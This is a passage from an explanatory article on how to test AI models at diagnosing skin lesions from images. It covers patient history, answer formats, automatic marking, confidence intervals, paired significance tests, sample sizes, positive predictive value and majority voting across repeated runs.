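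Most of the CNN's lead came from the harmless lesions. On the 100 lesions that needed care, the CNN named 62 correctly, GPT-6 Astra 55 and Claude Fable 5.1 46. On the 100 harmless ones, the CNN named 63 correctly, GPT-6 Astra 29 and Claude Fable 5.1 39. Lynch points out that all of these harmless lesions had worried a clinician enough to cut them out. When a VLM mistakes such a mole for a cancer, it is therefore flagging one that a clinician also suspected, while the CNN had probably been trained on many moles removed for the same reason. It is hard to guess whether the CNN would keep its lead on the plainly harmless moles seen in general practice.

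All of this comes from one dermatologist's web post, which used one set of lesions and one prompt. Lynch put the CNN online with a button that draws from the same 200 lesions, so readers can try it.

### The picture alone, or the history as well

Lynch's VLMs received no information about the patient's age, where on the body the lesion was, or whether it had changed, all of which a doctor would know. Published comparisons give mixed results on whether adding this information raises a model's score.

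An early study shows how much a model's diagnosis can depend on the written history rather than the picture. Pillai, Parappally-Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic and Treatment Capabilities of GPT-4 Vision in Dermatology*, used a ChatGPT release from September 2023, so their scores are only of historical interest. They started with 102 atlas pictures of nine common conditions and kept the 54 that two dermatologists both considered classic examples. From the picture alone, GPT-4V named the right disease 54% of the time. The team also wrote one typical case description per condition, and the model got eight of the nine right from the description alone. It again got eight of nine when given a picture as well, and missed squamous cell carcinoma both times.

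So the picture added nothing to the score. In three further checks, the model's answer followed the text each time. It had recognised squamous cell carcinoma from one picture alone, but answered wrongly when the team attached the description that had misled it. It also corrected its answers for two pictures it had misread when they came with good descriptions. Three checks are few, but any test that includes descriptions close to textbook entries risks measuring how well the model reads text rather than how well it interprets pictures.

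Later papers may cite a score without saying which input produced it. Liu and colleagues cite the same study for GPT-4V's "89% accuracy on 9 common conditions" without mentioning that this score came from written cases, or that the score from pictures was 54%.

More recent systems don't always benefit from extra information. When Dolphin and Knowles added patients' own reports to the SCIN photographs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved and Gemini 3 Flash got worse. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported a similar result for PanDerm, an image model built for dermatology. The version that used additional data scored 66.3% at naming the diagnosis, lower than the version that used only images. The researchers thought this was probably because the model had learned from close-ups, while the clinical photographs in the test were taken from further away and showed more. If so, the same extra data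 might help a model trained on photographs like those in the test.

A tester can run each case with and without the patient's history, which doubles the number of runs but shows what the history contributes. The history should contain only what the intended user would know. A patient can type that her mole has grown since spring, but she can't report that it has an irregular pigment network. When a tester compares two models, both need the same information, or the difference in their scores may only reflect the difference in what they were given.

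### A closed list or free text

Lynch's list of six diagnoses made the task easier in two ways. A blind guess is right one time in six, and the model can ignore conditions that aren't listed, such as a wart, a scar or a burst blood vessel. Doctors have no such list when they see a patient. A list also means deciding in advance which names count as the same diagnosis. Lynch counted Bowen's disease, an early squamous cell carcinoma confined to the outer layer of the skin, as squamous cell carcinoma. If a model can answer freely, somebody has to decide afterwards whether those two names match.

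For DermCase, Liu and colleagues collected 90,849 case reports from 45 dermatology journals and kept the openly licensed articles with at most four cases. They used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to turn these into 6,354 questions covering 2,101 conditions. Each question gives the patient's age, medical history and test results but leaves out the description of the skin, which the model has to get from the images. Some images are microscope pictures of tissue, so the task is more like a difficult case conference than a patient's question to a chatbot. A dermatologist reviewed 50 cases and found 86% of the questions medically sound, so perhaps one in seven has a flaw that no model can overcome.

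The team put these questions to 22 open VLMs, each with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Scores ranged from 4.3% to 26.1%, and MedGemma-27B scored highest. The team did not test any version of GPT, Claude or Gemini, which are probably much stronger.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the rarity of the diseases. They compare MedGemma-4B's 13.0% with the 71.8% that MedGemma had earlier scored on common diseases. But in the earlier test the model sorted pictures into 79 classes, while DermCase requires a free-text answer. Some of the drop must come from this change of format, and the two figures don't show how much. Some of the diseases are also common, since the two most frequent diagnoses in DermCase are basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma. Journals seldom publish ordinary examples of either, so these cases are probably unusual presentations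 of common cancers.

A cleaner way to measure the effect of the list is to ask about the same pictures twice, first without the list and then with it. The question without the list has to go in a separate conversation so that the model hasn't seen the options before it answers.

### What to do with "unsure"

A model that can decline to answer is safer for patients but harder to score. Suppose it answers "unsure" on 20 of 100 cases and gets 56 of the other 80 right. Its accuracy is 56% if the tester counts "unsure" as an error, and 70% if she leaves those cases out. If she had made it guess, it might have got five more right and scored 61%.

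Lynch kept all 200 lesions in the total, so a VLM received no credit for answering "unsure". The CNN always chose one of the six diagnoses, so it could be right by chance on any lesion. This could have slightly widened the gap between the CNN and the VLMs, depending on how often the VLMs answered "unsure". Pillai and colleagues also marked GPT-4V wrong when it described one melanoma without naming any disease.

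When Liu and colleagues scored lists of possible diagnoses, they averaged only over the cases where a model had supplied a list. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general-purpose model, did so in 69% of cases, so its average leaves out the other 31%. If it skipped the harder cases, the average overstates its performance. Reporting both the share of cases answered and the accuracy on those cases solves the problem, because readers can multiply the two to get the overall score. For example, a model that answers 80% of cases and gets 70% of those right has an overall score of 56%.

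### One diagnosis or several

Allowing a second choice raised GPT-6 Astra's score in Lynch's test from 42% to 67% without any change in its answers. The gap to the CNN barely changed, from 41 lesions to 39. Allowing several choices can therefore raise a model's score a lot without changing its rank, and a top-1 score from one study can't be meaningfully compared with a top-3 score from another.

GPT-6 Astra's first answer was wrong for 116 lesions, and its second was right for 50 of those (43%). The second answer was right for 46% of Claude Fable 5.1's errors and 64% of the CNN's. Guessing among the five remaining diagnoses would be right 20% of the time, so the VLMs' second choices carried information, though less than the CNN's.

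With a longer list of diseases there are two ways to do well. Precision is the share of the model's suggestions that appear on the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the model found. If the reference list has four diseases and a model names just one of them, its precision is 100% and its recall 25%. Some of the models that took DermCase came out in a very different order depending on the measure:

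| Model | Correct final diagnosis | Precision of list | Recall of list | Reasoning score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 26.1% | 37.5% | 60.7% | 56.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 20.6% | 67.1% | 22.8% | 18.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 19.1% | 75.0% | 17.9% | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.4% | 46.5% | 36.8% | 44.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | 13.0% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 37.6 |

LLaVA-Med had the highest precision of the five models, probably because it suggested very few diseases. MedGemma-4B got the fewest final diagnoses right but found nearly half of the diseases that belonged on the list of possible diagnoses. It would therefore be more useful than LLaVA-Med to a specialist looking for diseases she hadn't considered, but not to a patient who reads only the first line of the answer.

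The wording of the prompt can also make a ranked list unreliable. In the study by Pillai and colleagues, GPT-4V's first answer from the picture was right 54% of the time, yet its list of three diseases contained the correct one only 50% of the time, which the team found perplexing. The second figure can't be lower than the first if the list includes the first answer. The team had asked for the diagnosis and the "differential" (a doctor's list of possible diagnoses) in separate prompts, so the model may have treated the second prompt as a request for alternatives to its first answer. Asking once for the three most likely diagnoses, in order, avoids this problem. The number of diagnoses requested also matters, because a list of ten will contain the correct disease more often than a list of three.

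### Naming the disease or deciding what to do

General practitioners mainly need to know which patients they can send home, and Lynch asked about discharge as well as the diagnosis.

His examples show that a wrong diagnosis may or may not lead to the wrong decision about discharge. For a thin melanoma on the ear, both VLMs answered seborrhoeic keratosis and said that the patient could go home, which is the worst error possible in this test. For a seborrhoeic keratosis on the leg, both answered actinic keratosis and advised against discharge, which would mean an unnecessary appointment and perhaps a scar. A third lesion was a melanoma that had hardly any pigment. GPT-6 Astra was 95% confident that this one was a basal cell carcinoma, but a doctor who believed that would still not discharge the patient.

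Scoring the kind of lesion instead of the exact name reverses the ranking on melanoma. Of the 30 melanomas, the CNN named 13 correctly and GPT-6 Astra named eight. If we give credit whenever the first diagnosis is any of the four that need care, GPT-6 Astra gets at least 22, because it called another 14 basal cell carcinoma. The CNN gets 16, because it called eight naevi and six seborrhoeic keratoses, which are not among the four.

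This doesn't make GPT-6 Astra the safer tool. Its tendency to diagnose basal cell carcinoma also produced false alarms. Of the 50 lesions it wrongly gave that diagnosis, 14 were melanomas and at most 23 were squamous cell carcinomas or actinic keratoses, because it misnamed only 23 lesions of those two types. At least 13 were therefore harmless. Also, a user deciding whether to discharge a patient doesn't have to rely on the CNN's first choice, and can instead set a threshold for the combined score of the four serious diagnoses. Lynch set such a threshold without using the test lesions. A tester who used them to set it could pick whichever value happened to give the best result.

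Giving credit for the right kind of lesion can also hide serious errors. A basal cell carcinoma grows slowly, so a clinic may give it a later appointment than a melanoma. Delaying fourteen melanomas in this way would be serious, even though every one of those patients had a referral. Testers can address this by asking the model to choose between "send home", "routine appointment" and "urgent appointment", for example, and scoring the answer against the urgency that the true diagnosis required.

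It is best to ask the model for its decision directly. Inferring the decision from the diagnosis, as in the count above, assumes that the model would act on the diagnosis alone. But a model, like a doctor, may call a lesion a naevus and still advise a biopsy because it is unsure.

### Marking the answers

When the model chooses from six names, a short program can mark the answers. Free text is harder to mark because "ringworm" and "tinea corporis" are the same disease, while "psoriasis" and "eczema" are different diseases that appear in similar sentences. Software that matches spellings misses the synonyms. Dolphin and Knowles found that it may also penalise the model that gives the most specific answers.

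Liu and colleagues used two automatic methods. For the lists of possible diagnoses, they turned each disease name into a vector with DermLIP, a VLM that matches skin images to text, after placing the name in the phrase "a clinical dermatology photo of". They then computed the cosine similarity *c* between each suggestion and each disease on the reference list. Because DermLIP gives almost any two skin diseases a similarity between 0.6 and 1, they stretched the scale:

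*s* = (*c* − 0.6) / 0.4

A cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Pairs above a set threshold count as matches. Each disease can belong to only one match, so listing the same disease under three names doesn't raise a model's score.

Three dermatologists checked the method by judging which of two pairs of diagnoses was more alike. Their choices matched DermLIP's 78.0% of the time, against 52.7% for BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity. On 50 cases, they also rated how close the model's diagnosis was to the true one. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.35 for DermLIP and −0.01 for BERTScore, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Liu and colleagues call 0.35 a strong correlation. It is much better than no correlation, but DermLIP could still score many individual cases wrongly.

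For the final diagnosis they used another language model as the judge, which decided whether the answer and the reference meant the same disease. The dermatologists' check of DermLIP doesn't cover this judge, and a judge's mistakes can matter a good deal when scores are low. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *m* the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is then

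*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

If the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, a model with a true accuracy of 62% scores 61%, which hardly matters. A model with a true accuracy of 13% scores almost 17%, because far more of its answers are wrong and could be accepted by mistake. On a test as hard as DermCase, a lenient judge could add several points to a model's score.

Marking explanations is riskier still. Liu and colleagues had a language model grade each answer out of 100, with up to 30 points for the chain of reasoning, 25 each for interpreting the images and for weighing alternatives, 15 for laboratory results and 5 for medical knowledge. LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B came second of the 22 models on final diagnosis but last on this scale. It may have reached correct answers with hardly any explanation, or one of the two automatic markers may have misjudged it, and it isn't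 possible to tell which from the scores alone. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference explanations from the published reports, and the dermatologist who reviewed a sample of them found 10% of it clinically unsound.

Human graders also disagree, especially when they are judging something less definite than the name of a diagnosis. In a study by Pillai and colleagues, two dermatologists graded GPT-4V's treatment advice from 1 to 5 and agreed in only 37.5% of cases. They had also developed the case descriptions, so they knew what a good answer should contain before they read the model's.

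With 200 cases, people can mark every free-text answer. Two dermatologists who don't know which model wrote which answer can mark them separately, and a third can settle disagreements. Before they start, they need a written rule for near misses, such as whether "skin cancer" gets any credit when the diagnosis is melanoma. In a larger test, a language model can do the marking if dermatologists check random samples of the answers it accepted and the answers it rejected, which gives estimates of *f* and *m*. Publishing the raw answers lets others re-mark them under a different rule.

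## What a few hundred images can and cannot show

GPT-6 Astra would probably not have scored exactly 42% on another 200 lesions from the same archive, even with a fixed prompt and flawless marking, because some samples contain more easy cases than others. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's accuracy over the whole pool of similar lesions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urged researchers to report such intervals for language models and noted that most question-and-answer tests still lacked them.

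### The range around a score

The textbook 95% interval for a share *p* of *n* cases is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against relying on the theorem for small tests. They simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions per test, the textbook intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, and with fewer questions they did so less often. The formula fails when a model gets every case right. GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas in Lynch's test, for which the formula gives an interval of 100% ± 0%.

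Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead (or a simple Bayesian one), because it stayed close to 95% even in small tests:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For GPT-6 Astra's 84 correct answers out of 200, *p* is 0.42. The top of the fraction comes to 0.430 ± 0.069 and the bottom to 1.019, so the interval runs from 35% to 49%. For the 25 basal cell carcinomas it runs from 87% to 100%. These are the intervals for Lynch's totals and for the melanomas alone:

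| | Correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions, GPT-6 Astra | 84 of 200 | 42% | 35–49% |
| All lesions, Claude Fable 5.1 | 85 of 200 | 42.5% | 36–49% |
| All lesions, CNN | 125 of 200 | 62.5% | 56–69% |
| Melanoma, GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 30 | 27% | 14–44% |
| Melanoma, Claude Fable 5.1 | 11 of 30 | 37% | 22–54% |
| Melanoma, CNN | 13 of 30 | 43% | 27–61% |

Over all lesions, the CNN's interval lies well above the other two, so its lead is clear. On melanoma, the three intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily reverse with another 30 melanomas. The test is therefore weak evidence that the CNN is best at recognising melanoma, because that claim rests on five lesions.

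The intervals account only for chance in which lesions were sampled. They don't account for wrong labels, an unusual prompt, or differences between biopsied moles and those seen in general practice. Running the same case five times doesn't add independent cases either. The uncertainty about how GPT-6 Astra would perform elsewhere is therefore at least as wide as the 35–49% interval.

### Two models on the same images

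Comparing two separate intervals is a rough method, and it wastes information when both models were tested on the same images. Only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to decide which is better, because images that are easy or too hard for both don't distinguish them.

Suppose models A and B both answer the same 200 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 90 | 25 |
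| A wrong | 15 | 70 |

A scores 57.5% and B 52.5%, a lead of five points. McNemar's test ignores the 160 pictures on which the models were both right or both wrong. If the two were equally good, each of the other 40 would be like a coin toss, and we would expect a split of about 20 to 20. The test asks how often chance alone would give a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15. With *b* and *c* for the two counts, the usual approximation is

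(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (10 − 1)² / 40 = 2.0

In a table of the chi-squared distribution, this corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.15. Two equally good models would therefore produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%. When the models disagree on only a few pictures, researchers can calculate the *p*-value exactly by adding up the coin-toss probabilities. *evalci*, a free software library for such comparisons (Chandrahas, 2026), switches to the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

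If we had treated the two scores as coming from different sets of pictures, the *p*-value would have been 0.31, so pairing helped, though not enough. How much it helps depends on how often the models disagree. If A alone had been right on 12 pictures and B alone on 2, A's lead would still be five points, but the *p*-value would be about 0.01. Two papers can report the same scores on the same number of images but support different conclusions, which is a good reason to publish each model's answer to each case.

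Lynch's totals don't show which lesions each model got right, but they do limit the possibilities. GPT-6 Astra got 84 of 200 right and the CNN got 125, so both must have been right on at least nine of the same lesions. With that smallest possible overlap, the CNN alone was right on 116 and GPT-6 Astra alone on 75, which still gives a *p*-value of about 0.004. The CNN's overall lead is therefore significant however the answers were paired. For melanoma, the pairing most favourable to the CNN is that it got right all eight melanomas that GPT-6 Astra did, plus five more. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time, so the melanoma gap isn't significant under any pairing.

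A *p*-value of 0.15 doesn't show that A and B are equally good either. The 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points, so A could be slightly worse than B or much better. If the true rates are 12.5% of pictures where only A is right and 7.5% where only B is right, a tester needs about 630 pictures for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Researchers in medical imaging often claim smaller leads on fewer images. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 image-classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference. Among papers with a separate test set, the median set had 500 images, and the median gap in accuracy between the best two methods was one percentage point. Only 13% of the papers tested whether the gap could be due to chance. The team estimated that the probability that the winning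 method was not really better exceeded 5% in 86% of the papers and 30% in 58% of them. Establishing a one-point lead would take at least eight times the median number of images, or about 4,000.

They didn't have the papers' raw answers, so they estimated from other data how often two models are right on the same image. Their conclusions held when they varied that estimate. Small VLM tests have one advantage, which is that strong and weak models often differ by much more than one point. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) measured how far apart two models' scores must be for a small random sample of questions to rank them reliably. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of text questions, the gap had to be about six points with 50 questions and a little over four with 100. Ranking two models correctly is easier than proving a difference with McNemar's test, so these figures are an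 optimistic estimate of what a small test can detect.

### When a model misses nothing

Showing that a model is safe takes much more data than comparing models, where some doubt is tolerable. Suppose a model flags every one of 60 melanomas. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* cases would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *m* gives approximately 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. With 60 melanomas, the model could therefore have a perfect result and still have a true miss rate of nearly 5%, or about 50 in every 1,000 patients with melanoma.

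GPT-6 Astra correctly named all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but by the rule of three it could still miss as many as 12% of such cases. (The Wilson interval above gave 13% because it allows for error in both directions.) *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 12 of the 60 melanomas were on dark skin and the model missed none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate for dark skin would be about 22%. This figure comes from the exact formula, since the rule of three is slightly off for so few cases.

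Drug researchers have the same problem when a trial records no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. The equivalent question for a test on skin images is how good the reference diagnosis was, because no formula can correct for a melanoma that both the model and the panel missed.

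### How many cancers, and how many patients

A tester who wants to estimate sensitivity can work out the number of cases beforehand. Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, give the standard formula. For an expected sensitivity *S*, a margin of error *L* on either side, and a share π of patients who have the disease,

patients needed = 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) / (*L*² × π)

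For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of five points, the formula without π gives 73, the number of cancers needed. The test then needs 146 images if half of them show cancer, but 3,650 people if they come from a practice where 2% of suspicious spots are cancers. *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women*, a study of women referred with a breast lump, used the same formula and also arrived at 73 cancers, but needed only 365 patients because a fifth of them had cancer.

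Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of patients needed. A margin of 2.5 points would take 292 cancers, or 14,600 patients at a prevalence of 2%. Estimating specificity in such a practice takes far fewer patients, since nearly everyone is healthy. About 250 would be enough to estimate a specificity of 80% to within five points, but only around five of them would have cancer, so a study of this size would provide almost no information about how often cancers are missed.

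The figure of 73 is slightly too low because the formula comes from the textbook interval. If a model catches 69 of 73 cancers, the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 98%, with its lower end eight points below the estimate. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a set of recommendations for evaluating blood tests for an enzyme deficiency, recommends 94 diseased cases for an interval ten points wide at the same sensitivity. A tester needs about 140 cancers to be able to report a sensitivity of "at least 90%" after observing 95%.

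Few researchers used to do this arithmetic. Malhotra and Indrayan cite a survey of diagnostic studies published in five leading eye journals in 2005, in which one of 40 papers reported calculating a sample size before the study began.

Collecting the 73 cancers from an archive and skipping the 3,577 healthy patients is sensible for a first test. But archives hold few of the cancers that doctors overlook, and finding those accounts for most of the larger study's cost.

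### Why a positive answer means less in practice

Half of Lynch's lesions needed treatment or follow-up. Test sets often have a mix like this, because a set with 2% cancers would waste most of its images, but it makes a model's warnings look far more trustworthy than they would be in use. The chance that a flagged lesion is really a cancer, the positive predictive value, depends on the prevalence π as well as on sensitivity and specificity:

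positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The table shows the results for 1,000 lesions when a model has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The middle column uses a prevalence of 5.6%, from NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026). Of the 61,539 people with suspected skin cancer who got an answer that month, 3,469 had cancer.

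| Per 1,000 lesions | Test set, 50% cancer | English referrals, 5.6% | General practice example, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 450 | 51 | 18 |
| False alarms | 100 | 189 | 196 |
| Cancers missed | 50 | 6 | 2 |
| A positive answer is right | 82% | 21% | 8% |
| A negative answer is wrong | 11% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The model performs equally well in all three columns, but its positive answers go from being right four times in five to being right one time in twelve. If a paper reports only how often the model's cancer diagnoses were right, and not the mix of lesions, a general practitioner can't work out how likely a positive answer is to be right for her patients.

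The last row improves as prevalence falls, which can be just as misleading. At 2% prevalence, a model that called every lesion harmless would be right 98% of the time, so getting 99.7% of all-clears correct is much less impressive than it sounds.

These calculations also assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one setting to the next. Specificity will probably be higher outside a biopsied set, which would improve the figures in the right-hand columns. But at 2% prevalence, a specificity of 80% would have to rise to about 98% before half of the alarms were real.

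At least one skin-cancer app has produced false alarms in practice. *AI-based skin cancer detection* discusses an app whose developers reported a sensitivity of 87–95% and a specificity of 70–78%. With those figures and a prevalence of 2%, 6–8% of its warnings would be correct. When the app became widely available, its users had more insurance claims for benign lesions than people who didn't use it. They also had more lesions diagnosed overall, so some of the extra care may have helped them.

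### Smaller groups and more comparisons

In a test of 200 images, the results for melanoma, children or dark skin may each rest on far fewer images. Bowyer and colleagues argue that each subgroup needs its own interval, because subgroups differ in difficulty and the overall sample size doesn't show how precise the result is for any one of them. If a model gets eight out of ten cases on dark skin right, the interval for its accuracy on dark skin runs from 49% to 94%.

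Differences between groups are harder still to establish, because the groups contain different patients, so pairing no longer helps. Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 lesions on light skin and 60% on 100 lesions on dark skin. The interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 23 points. A test of this size could easily miss a ten-point gap, which would be a serious failing. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the tester needs about 350 lesions in each group. Most of the public collections could not supply that many cancers on dark skin. A finding of "no significant difference by skin tone" in a study of a few hundred images is therefore close to meaningless unless the study also reports the interval for the difference.

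Splitting the data also creates more chances of a false finding. In 20 independent comparisons between things that are really equal, the chance that at least one gives a *p*-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's correction limits this risk by multiplying the smallest of *k* *p*-values by *k*, the next smallest by *k* − 1, and so on, and raising any result that is lower than the one before it to match. Lynch's three models give three pairwise comparisons. Even in the worst case for the CNN, its *p*-values against the two VLMs are about 0.004 and 0.005, and Holm's correction raises both to about 0.01, so its overall lead is still significant at the 0.05 level.

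Chandrahas applied the same correction to the 36 pairs in a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a text test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, all 1.3 points or less, were not significant. He had only the overall scores, so he couldn't use a paired test, which might have separated some of those neighbours. Still, if 14,000 questions can't always separate first place from second, the middle of a ranking of nine VLMs on 200 skin images will be mostly noise.

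Reporting only the best of many prompts also overstates a model's accuracy. If ten prompts each had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors on the same 100 images, the best would score about 58% on average. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Christodoulou and colleagues name repeated testing on one test set as a major source of false claims in medical imaging.

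Some prompts are better than others, so a tester can't ignore the choice. Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, found that the position of the correct answer in a list of options changed accuracy by up to ten points on medical image questions. They used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may be less affected. When the list of diagnoses is fixed, shuffling its order for each case keeps this effect from favouring one disease. It is safest to choose the rest of the prompt on one set of images and report the score on another. The tester should also write down the main comparison before running anything, and present any other findings as ideas for the next test.

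### The thirty-case study

An early comparison of chatbots with specialists had most of these problems. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Dermatological Diagnosis* (Yamamura, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots and 11 dermatologists on 30 cases drawn at random from a Japanese dermatology journal, half of them tumours and half inflammatory diseases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right disease in 80% of cases, and ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each did so in 70%. The dermatologists averaged 65.4%, with individual scores from 43% to 90%. All three models are long out of date, but people still cite studies of this kind as evidence that chatbots match specialists.

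The cases came with the patient's history, test results and microscope images of the tissue, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models diagnose from a photograph alone. The scores are also very uncertain. Claude scored 24 out of 30, with an interval of 63–90%, which ranges from slightly below the average dermatologist to the level of the best one. On the 15 tumours alone it scored 87%, with an interval of 62–96%.

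Yamamura and colleagues published the result of every case, so we can compare the models case by case. Claude was right and ChatGPT-4o wrong on four cases, and the reverse happened once. The exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.38, so Claude's ten-point lead could easily be chance. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini had identical scores but disagreed on eight cases, four in each direction.

The team compared the scores of the three chatbots and 11 dermatologists, found no significant difference (*p* = 0.448), and described the chatbots' performance as comparable. But with only three chatbot scores, the test would miss all but very large differences. To support a claim of equality, the team needed to decide beforehand the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lay within that limit. If two readers disagree on 20% of cases, narrowing that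 interval to plus or minus five percentage points takes just over 300 cases.

They also wrote that the chatbots did particularly well on rare and complex diseases. Claude and ChatGPT-4o each scored 50% on the cases that at most a quarter of the dermatologists got right. There were four such cases, so each model got two right, and the interval is 15–85%. The comparison would also favor almost any other reader, because the group includes only cases that most of the dermatologists got wrong.

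### What a small test does well

A small test can still be useful. Showing that a model is safe or slightly better than another takes a lot of data, but showing that something is badly wrong often takes very little. Suppose a company claims a sensitivity of 90% and its model misses 8 of the first 20 cancers. If the claim were true, a result at least that bad would happen about once in 2,400 tests. The tester can stop there, without collecting the other 53 cancers needed for a precise estimate.

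The 30 melanomas in Lynch's test are too few to rank the three models, but they are enough to show that GPT-6 Astra very probably names fewer than half of the melanomas correctly on lesions like these, since its interval ends at 44%. The test shows even more clearly that it overuses "basal cell carcinoma". Twenty pictures would have been enough to show that MedGemma-4B usually gives a diagnosis even when the lesion is masked.

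A small test is more likely to reveal common failures than rare ones. With 30 pictures, a tester has a 96% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that affects 10% of cases, but only a 26% chance if it affects 1%. Thirty well-chosen cases are thus a good first screen. They cost a few dollars at most in model fees, and a dermatologist can read every answer in an afternoon. Reading the answers also reveals problems that no score would show, such as a model that fails to use the second image.

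Only models that pass the screen are worth testing in a larger study, which needs enough cancers to provide some evidence about safety and images that weren't used to choose the model or the prompt.

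## How majority voting changes accuracy

A majority vote over repeated runs can change the answer scored for each case, for better or worse, but it doesn't add cases to the test.

### The procedure

The tester chooses the number of runs, *k*, before seeing any results. She asks the same question about the same image *k* times, each time in a new conversation, and keeps the most common answer. If the answers are free text, she has to merge synonyms before counting. Otherwise three runs that answer "melanoma", "malignant melanoma" and "superficial spreading melanoma" would lose to two that answer "naevus". She also needs a rule for runs without a usable answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, left them out of the count.

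Majority voting also needs a rule for ties. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined votes of 50 runs each. Ties occurred in 7.5% of votes on competition maths questions, where any number can be an answer, and in 0.8% on questions with four options. Ties are more common in small votes, because three runs can easily give three different diagnoses. Software often breaks ties by taking the first answer in a fixed order. On Lynch's list of six diagnoses, alphabetical order would always favour actinic keratosis over melanoma. Choosing at random avoids this, though a clinic might prefer to choose the more dangerous disease.

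On a question with two possible answers, such as cancer or not, an odd number of runs rules out ties. If the tester breaks ties at random, adding one more run to an odd number doesn't change the average accuracy, so two runs are as accurate as one, and four as accurate as three.

The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the theorem for a group choosing between two options, where members vote independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. As such a group grows, its probability of reaching the right decision rises towards certainty. If each member's chance is below one half, the opposite happens, and a single voter does better than any larger group.

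Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting to language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled up to 40 answers to each question, discarded the reasoning and took the most common final answer. They expected this to work because a hard problem often has several valid routes to the right answer, while mistakes are less likely to lead to the same wrong answer.

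### Three runs on a two-way question

Suppose the question is whether a lesion is cancer, and let *p* be the chance that a single run is right about one particular image. The chance that all three runs are right is *p*³. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

Subtracting *p* gives the change from a single run, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). The change is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below. Three votes never raise the chance of a correct answer on an image by as much as ten percentage points, and the gain is largest when *p* is about 0.79.

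A real test contains images with many different values of *p*. In this invented example, there are 200 images in four groups, and the table gives the average number of right answers:

| Images | Chance that one run is right | One run | Three votes | Nine votes | Endless votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.9 | 72 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 80 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 24 | 25.9 | 29.3 | 40 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 16 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 0 |
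| 40 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| All 200 | | 114 (57%) | 118 (59%) | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) |

Voting makes the model more accurate on the 120 images it usually gets right and less accurate on the other 80. The gains in the second group exactly cancel the losses in the third. Voting also removes eight occasional errors on the easy images but loses two lucky correct answers on the hardest ones, for a net gain of six images. Nine votes are enough for almost the full gain. However, a difference of six images out of 200 is too small for a test of this size to establish.

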